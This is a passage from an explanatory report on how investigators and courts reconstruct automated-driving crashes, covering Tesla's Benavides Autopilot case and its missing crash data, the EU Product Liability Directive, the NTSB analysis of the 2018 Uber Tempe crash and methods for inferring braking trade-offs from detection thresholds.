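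From these reports, the agency learns that a crash happened and roughly how. They are more useful for choosing which crashes to investigate than for explaining one. The public sees even less, because companies can claim that the software version and the written account of the crash are confidential. Companies also miss crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record, so Tesla's count of incidents is also incomplete, even though it is far higher than Ford's.

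If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can send the manufacturer an information request, which is a list of questions with a deadline. It can ask for every complaint, crash video, software change and internal test on a subject, and send other carmakers the same questions for comparison. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. An information request is a much stronger tool than the crash reports because it covers design decisions and can reveal a pattern across many crashes. But the agency still has to notice when an answer is incomplete, as with Cruise's account of its 2023 crash in San Francisco.

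### Discovery and trade secrets

Someone who sues in an American court can demand evidence through discovery. The claimant's lawyers can request documents and data, send the company written questions, question its engineers under oath and inspect the car. They don't need to wait for a safety investigation, which most crashes never get. But they have to describe what they want. A lawyer who asks for "crash data" may receive a spreadsheet of speeds and never learn that the car also saved a video.

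Companies often object that the material contains trade secrets. Judges rarely let them withhold relevant evidence altogether for that reason. Instead, the judge issues a protective order limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. Typically the lawyers and named experts can read confidential documents but can't publish them or use them in another case. To review source code, the experts may have to work on an offline computer in a room that the company or its lawyers control, and print only a limited number of pages.

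This is a reasonable compromise for the case at hand. A competitor could profit from a carmaker's code or test results, and a company that expected its rivals to read its logs would have a reason to keep fewer of them. But if the case settles, the experts normally have to return or destroy the documents, so the next injured person starts without them and the public learns little about the fault.

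### The crash in Key Largo

The dispute over crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla* is unusually well documented because the case went to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the mostly agreed facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

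McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He settled with the victims separately. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, both arguing that Autopilot was defective. To support that claim, they wanted to know what the car had detected.

### The missing data package

The same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how Tesla normally gets this evidence. After a crash, the car's computer gathers its data into a compressed package called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network. Tesla unpacks the snapshot and distributes the files across its servers. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video", which is camera footage overlaid with what the system detected and planned.

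Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, according to court documents, Tesla's servers acknowledged receiving the snapshot soon after the crash and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file removes it from the directory but leaves its contents in memory until the computer overwrites them. The evidence was therefore still in the car, but any restart or software update might have destroyed it.

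About two months later, a police investigator, Corporal David Riso, took the Autopilot computer and the computer behind the central screen to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could and told Riso that the data was corrupted. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reports that the technician had never retrieved Autopilot data and agreed at trial that the job was outside his expertise. The technician also swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Tesla later withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.

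Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which is strongly critical of the company, quotes Riso's testimony about requesting the data. He said a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to write in his request letter. The police received call logs, the owner's manual, and other material, but not the snapshot.

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. By the district court's account, Tesla said it had searched its servers using the identification numbers of the Autopilot computer and the trip. It found the forward camera's video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded the car had never sent one. In March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented videos that existed. In May, Tesla told the court it had no other log data.

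In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to find out what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because this could have destroyed the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could examine the data himself, and they inspected the computers together on 30 October. He worked from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything in the memory, including unlinked files. Within minutes he found the crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019. Tesla then accepted that the data had been on its servers from the start.

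### Mistake or concealment?

The plaintiffs claimed Tesla had deliberately hidden the data. They said that somebody had tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers, that Tesla had steered the police away from it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They also pointed out that Tesla had said it could not make an augmented video, even though it was producing such videos at the time for two cases in California. They asked the judge to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective.

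Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It said it had searched where such data is normally stored and had no reason to try the unconventional recovery methods that the plaintiffs' consultant used. It offered to pay for the trouble it had caused. Its lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla had no motive to hide data that showed the driver had time to react.

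Testimony from Tesla's staff did not clear this up. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a software manager on the Autopilot team thought somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. According to a summary on the law firm Singleton's website, the manager also thought the deletion was probably accidental. Bolado (2025), in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*, reports that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the judge's finding that Tesla had possessed the data all along. Perhaps someone removed the assembled package or its index entry while the files remained elsewhere on the servers, but the sanctions order does not establish whether that happened.

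In that order, dated 14 April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She described a "negligent failure" to find and produce it in time. The plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial, so the delay had not damaged their case. She refused the severe penalties they wanted but ordered Tesla to pay their legal and expert costs related to the snapshot and the video.

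This ruling is the most reliable account of Tesla's conduct, though the court was deciding whether the plaintiffs had met a very high standard of proof for bad faith and did not find that Tesla had searched well. For an investigator, Tesla's intent matters less than the fact that it told a court it had no more data when the data was on its servers, and that only a copy outside its control proved otherwise.

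Courts punish companies more harshly when evidence of intent is stronger. According to CleanTechnica (2025), a judge in another Florida lawsuit over a death found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce documents. Four days before the sanctions hearing, Tesla handed over about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless", Electrek reports. The most severe penalty is losing the case by default. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how this happened to AllRide, a self-driving firm accused of taking a competitor's technology, after it left automatic deletion running on its email server.

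### What the recovered data showed

According to the district court's summary-judgment order, the car had detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or start emergency braking. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car recorded no reason. About 66 seconds before impact, the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it.

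The augmented video that the hacker made shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also claimed that log data from the other computer showed a radar detection from more than 350 feet. The differences between these distances matter a great deal. At a steady 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, and with full braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of detection, they work out as follows:

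| Detection | Distance | Time to impact | Speed at impact with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar echo (the plaintiffs' claim) | 107 m | 3.9 s | The car stops after 55 m |
| Vehicle, in the augmented video | 52 m | 1.9 s | About 24 km/h (15 mph) |
| Pedestrian, in the augmented video | 35 m | 1.3 s | About 60 km/h (37 mph) |

These figures favor the plaintiffs because they leave out the time real brakes take to build up force and the software's need for more than one detection before acting. To avoid the collision altogether, the car would have had to brake on the radar echo alone, or almost alone. A warning would also have needed to come early enough for the driver to react. McGee had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

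Both sides therefore used the same data to support their case. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to stop if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him. The data could not settle whether a car built in 2019 should have braked for a vehicle parked outside its lane. Tesla said its emergency braking was not designed to do this and that no car on sale at the time could have done it. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged he had not concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. The two sides also disputed whether McGee had disabled it by pressing the accelerator.

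A stronger part of the case didn't depend on the snapshot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge let the jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for and because it did too little to keep them attentive. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months of ownership. Each disabled Autopilot after he had ignored its warnings, but he could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive. The evidence for this argument was the owner's manual, the design of the lockout and the car's record of earlier trips.

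### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and the harm to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

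Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that the dispute over the data had turned the jury against it. According to Tesla, the judge had ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, yet she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was only guessing at the jurors' reasons, but Tesla's complaint has some merit, because a company's conduct after a crash is very weak evidence of whether its car was defective beforehand.

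Judge Bloom rejected the request in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in July in support of Tesla, argues that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and more rear-end collisions. The attorneys general of the three states also supported Tesla and asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

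Other claimants may not be able to recover data this way. The police happened to keep the computers for five years, whereas insurers often sell a wrecked car for parts. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until someone has established what happened. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, adds that a memory card behind the dashboard may hold data going back to the day of purchase, although the data is difficult to extract. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

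### The EU Product Liability Directive

Manufacturers will soon face greater consequences under European law for withholding such evidence. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, even if they cause harm years later. The new directive covers movable goods and expressly includes software, whether in a car or in the cloud, so it applies to AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

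People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. They can't claim for purely financial loss, so the clients of the fraudulent investment assistant described earlier would probably have to rely on other law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault when AI caused the damage.

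Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. In December 2025, for example, Germany's government adopted a bill to do this. A directive binds states rather than companies, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants may have to rely on its older rules. Its courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form.

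Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

Even with full disclosure, technical or scientific complexity can make it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove the defect, the causal link or both. If she shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely, the court must presume it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut this presumption and the earlier ones.

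In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs failed to have the car treated as defective because they could not prove bad faith. Article 10 of the directive does not mention bad faith, so a negligent failure to disclose might have been enough for a presumption of defect. But the presumption applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a court that believed Tesla's statement that it had no snapshot would have had no grounds to penalise the company until somebody recovered the copy in the car.

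### A claimant who cannot explain the decision

Suppose a car first sold in 2027 hits a cyclist in daylight in 2028 without braking. A single neural network is driving the car. The cyclist has a witness, her medical records and a video from the car behind, which make her claim plausible. She asks the court for the car's camera images, brake commands and software version, and for the company's test results for cyclists.

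If the company refuses to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court would probably also presume that the defect caused the collision, because hitting a cyclist is a typical result of failing to detect cyclists.

If the company discloses everything, her expert finds that the cyclist was visible in the images for the last 40 metres. At 50 km/h the car needed only about 14 metres to stop. But, as with other end-to-end systems, the expert can't tell from the record why the network did not brake. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the company could argue that she has identified no defect.

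Under Article 10, she can argue that the network's complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and then has to show only that a defect is likely. The company's test results might show that. If the version in her car failed to brake for 6 of 200 cyclists in similar light, and the previous version for 1 of 200, a court could reasonably find a defect likely and presume it. If both versions had failed for 1 of 200, her case would be much weaker, because a single failure to brake doesn't show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

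The company could then rebut the presumption, for example with data showing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. It would need evidence of this kind, because the presumption exists to deal with networks that nobody can explain. Courts have not yet decided what counts as "excessively difficult" or how likely a defect has to be.

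## How were the software's decisions reconstructed after the 2018 Tempe crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system had been driving for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not brake for her.

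Investigators learned much more about the software's decisions in the Tempe crash than in either BlueCruise case. The main accounts are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software.

### The evidence

Uber gave the investigators data on the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads. At their request, it also supplied a playback of what the sensors had detected and how the car had moved, which they used to build a timeline. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The NTSB compared the two sources and found that they matched on the car's motion. The comparison is a good check on the speeds, but only Uber's data showed how the software had classified Herzberg.

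Other evidence contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which Uber's staff reported problems, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

The video was also misleading. Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have avoided her. Four days later, police placed an officer with a bicycle and dark clothes at the edge of the road at the same time of night. A colleague driving the car towards the officer at 5 mph could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) before the point of impact. The driver was looking for a pedestrian, which made the officer easier to spot. But investigators who visited the site at night also found it much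 better lit than the video suggests.

The investigators' account of the system changed during the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released in May 2018, Uber had said that the car could not perform emergency braking under computer control, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. By the final report, the investigators had found that the system could brake fairly hard under certain conditions and that it had sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

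### From detection to impact

Uber's modular system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), then classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and from a goal (an assumption about where objects of that class usually go). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane.

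Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. She crossed the area where two left-turn lanes begin and then the left through lane before the car hit her in the right through lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No response; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | No response |
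| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | No response to her; plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No response |
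| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

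The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The data does not show whether the car had begun the gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, which the NTSB attributes to a slight communication delay. The speeds suggest that it had, because the car's deceleration rose from about 1.2 metres per second squared during the previous second to about 3.7 during the last fifth of a second. But over such a short interval, a small timing error would change the 3.7 figure a lot. Any such slowdown would have made little difference to Herzberg, since even braking at the system's limit for that long would have reduced the speed by less than 3 mph.

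### The data that the software did not use

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her tracking history, the series of points across the road where it had already detected her. When it predicted at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact that she would travel along the left lane, it used only the last 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of her movement, respectively, and the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

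The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class. It assumed that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from Herzberg's speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The software seems not to have used the radar's early estimate of her speed either. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

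The effect is clearest at 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software detected the pedestrian partly in the car's lane, treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

A simple straight-line forecast from the pedestrian's tracking history could probably have predicted, almost four seconds before impact, that she would cross the car's path. She was about 10 feet (3 metres) from the kerb of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact, and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. That lane began about 20 feet (6 metres) from the kerb, judging by the lane widths that the NTSB gives. At the same pace, she would take another 2.4 seconds to cross it and would reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software first placed her there.

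Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this. The final report concludes that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers had set two limits on automatic braking. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. Its deceleration could change at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it would take 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum from a steady speed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system classed the situation as an emergency.

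In an emergency, the software held back from braking for one second, which was called "action suppression". During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without using maximum braking to make the crash less severe.

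Under these rules, the software would almost never brake hard for a real obstacle. If stopping in time already required harder braking than the limits allowed, it would normally require even harder braking a second later, unless the obstacle had moved away.

Uber said it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. That was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these crashes. Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

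The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. But it criticized the combination of the delay and a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because together they made the system rely even more on the operator.

### What earlier braking would have achieved

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what would have happened if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. At that point it was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). It was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact, based on the average of the speeds recorded from then until the collision.

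If the brakes had immediately slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached Herzberg at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 metres per second (17.5 mph).

With the limit on how quickly braking can increase, the car's deceleration after t seconds is 5t metres per second squared. By then it has slowed by 2.5t² metres per second and travelled 19.3t − (5/6)t³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres to the pedestrian in about 1.23 seconds, before braking reaches the permitted maximum, and hits her at about 15.5 metres per second, or 35 mph.

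Uber raised the rate limit to 20 metres per second cubed after the crash, which gives a result in between:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the gentle slowing recorded | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², changing at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², changing at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17.5 mph (28 km/h) |

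These figures assume that the brakes responded without delay, that Herzberg was still in the way and that the braking built up from zero. But the car was already slowing gently for its turn. If the braking had built up from that level, the impact speed with the original rate limit would have been about 31 mph.

Changing just one of Uber's rules would have helped very little. Without the one-second delay, the software would still have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and it would not have braked hard. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed the software to brake to soften a crash, the car would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the pedestrian at about 37 mph, even with no rate limit. To cut the impact speed to 17.5 mph, Uber would have had to drop the delay, the rate limit and the rule against braking to soften a crash.

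The software's failure to predict Herzberg's path probably mattered more than its braking rules. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had roughly 47 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding either limit. If the software had correctly predicted her path at that point, the situation would not have been an emergency under Uber's definition, and the one-second delay would not have applied.

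### Volvo's disabled brakes

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

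This result needs some caution because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It is also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. The NTSB says that the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at about 43 mph would slow to about 15 mph at best. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better evidence. It used the same model and speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

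When Uber resumed road testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. These changes resolved the technical conflict between the two systems, so Volvo's braking could stay on while Uber's system drove.

### Uber's rerun

The investigators asked Uber how its later changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

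If the classification and prediction were as Uber reported, the last claim is easy to believe, because the car had far more room than it needed to stop. The rerun is also good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her in time, although the car's software could not make use of it.

The rerun can't show which change produced the different result. The new version kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, had new braking rules and, according to the NTSB, included "other changes". Most of the changes the investigators describe affect what the software does after classifying an object, so they don't explain why the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

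Uber also ran the test itself and had an interest in a good result. Its engineers had known about this crash for months while they worked on the software, so success on this one recording is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other pedestrians. Rerunning the March version with one change, such as keeping the tracking history, would have been more informative, but neither NTSB report describes such a test.

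### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

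The board found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited two other contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

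The evidence against Uber came more from its staff and records than from the car. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber knew that operators were breaking its phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving division had a technical safety team but no formal safety plan and no manager for operational safety. However, the operator had been trained on the phone rule, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated it.

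The board listed the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path in its findings, as a limitation that Uber did not manage adequately, but left it out of the probable cause. Someone who reads only the probable cause would therefore learn very little about why the car did not brake. The board reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, so safety depends on the layers of protection around it. That is a sensible approach to a test programme, but the log could not establish whether the operator or the software should count as the main cause, because either an attentive operator or a correct prediction would probably have prevented the crash.

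### Why this reconstruction was possible

Because the system was modular and its log preserved the result of each step, investigators could see that it had detected Herzberg, predicted her path incorrectly and then withheld braking. The car was also a test vehicle, and its developer needed detailed recordings to improve the software. A manufacturer has less reason to keep so much data from cars it has sold.

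The investigators also benefited from the developer's cooperation. The NTSB lists three members of the group that examined the automation: one of its own investigators, a senior manager from Uber and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber's log recorded the one-second period without braking, but the investigators needed knowledge of the design to establish that this was deliberate, what the limits were and why the company had chosen them. Uber provided the explanation about false alarms, and the published reports contain no measurements of how often they occurred before the crash.

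Even with this access, the investigators did not fully explain why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but assigned them no goal, which would explain why it predicted her path incorrectly but not why it misclassified her. The bicycle at her side or the poor light may have confused the classifier, but investigators cannot tell from the log which explanation is right. To find out, they would have had to run the same classifier on altered versions of the sensor data, for example with the bicycle removed.

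## How can the safety trade-offs built into a system be recovered?

Uber told investigators of the Tempe crash that the car's one-second delay before braking was deliberate, and explained the reason for it. A company that expects a lawsuit may say less, and in some systems nobody made the choice explicitly. In either case, investigators have to infer the trade-off from the system's settings, its behaviour in tests or the company's documents.

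There are several places to look:

| Place | Example of a choice | What it reduces | What it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Brake only when confidence in an obstacle is high | False alarms | Missed hazards |
| Planner's cost function | Give more weight to travel time | Delay | Close passes |
| Limit on manoeuvres | Cap the braking force | Harsh braking for nothing | The speed of some collisions |
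| Fallback rule | Pull over after a crash | Blocked lanes and further collisions | Movement when the car should stay still |
| Training objective | Minimise the average error over all recordings | Errors in ordinary driving | Errors in rare emergencies |
| Release decision | Keep cars on the road while engineers fix a fault | Loss of service | Exposure to the fault |

A planner scores possible paths with a formula called a cost function, which usually multiplies delay, discomfort and closeness to other road users by fixed weights and adds the results. Investigators who have the code can read the weights, but the software contains no record of the decision to release it.

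Companies sometimes describe a trade-off after a crash without saying how much weight each risk was given. In a 2022 recall filing, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, wrote that its car had stopped for a speeding vehicle because the car had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. An investigator can learn from this that the planner compared two risks, but not how it balanced severity against probability.

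### Working back from a threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that an object ahead is a real hazard, and can either brake or carry on. Let C_false be the harm from braking for nothing, which covers the jolt, the delay and the chance of being hit from behind, and let C_miss be the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision and does no harm when the hazard is real.

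The expected cost of braking is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1 per cent.

An investigator can infer the trade-off from the decision threshold. A threshold t implies that C_miss / C_false = (1 − t) / t, so a threshold of 0.2 means that a miss was weighted four times as heavily as a false alarm. Of the objects that score exactly 0.2, one in five is real, so the car brakes unnecessarily four times for each real hazard among them.

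A finding that a system treated a death as only four times as bad as a jolt would look terrible in court. But the ratio is unreliable if the assumptions used to calculate it are wrong, and they often are.

The most common problem is that the software's scores are not calibrated, so they don't match how often the objects turn out to be real. If only 2 per cent of the objects that score 0.2 are real, a threshold score of 0.2 corresponds to a true probability of 0.02, and the ratio is 49. Ford's BlueCruise required a confidence level of 5 for emergency braking, but its scale did not express probabilities, so investigators can't apply the formula to it without data on how often each level was right.

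Braking may also only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. If it removes half the harm, a threshold of 0.2 implies a ratio of eight. Many systems brake only if a detection persists over several readings or two sensors agree, so they require more evidence than the threshold alone indicates.

The engineers may never have compared the two costs. They may have kept a default of 0.5, copied the number from an earlier product or raised it until test drivers stopped complaining. In those cases, the implied ratio still describes how the car behaves, but not what anyone believed about the costs.

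### Threshold sweeps and scenario tests

A threshold sweep avoids the calibration problem. The investigator runs the detector on recordings in which the real hazards are known, repeats this at different thresholds and counts the errors. Suppose recordings with 200 real hazards give these results:

| Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 27 |

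Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches six more hazards but adds 12 false alarms, or two per extra hazard. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches two more hazards and adds another 12 false alarms, or six per extra hazard. A company that had these figures and chose 0.2 was willing to accept two false alarms per extra hazard but not six. This gives a range for the ratio the company would accept, and the range holds whatever the scores mean. It does depend on the recordings, so if they contain few pedestrians at night, the sweep can't show much about the trade-off in a night-time death.

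In a scenario test, the investigator stages a situation on a track or in a simulator and varies it, for instance by moving a dummy into the car's path at different speeds. A regulator can do this with only black-box access to the system. The test can also reveal fallback rules, which ordinary driving rarely triggers.

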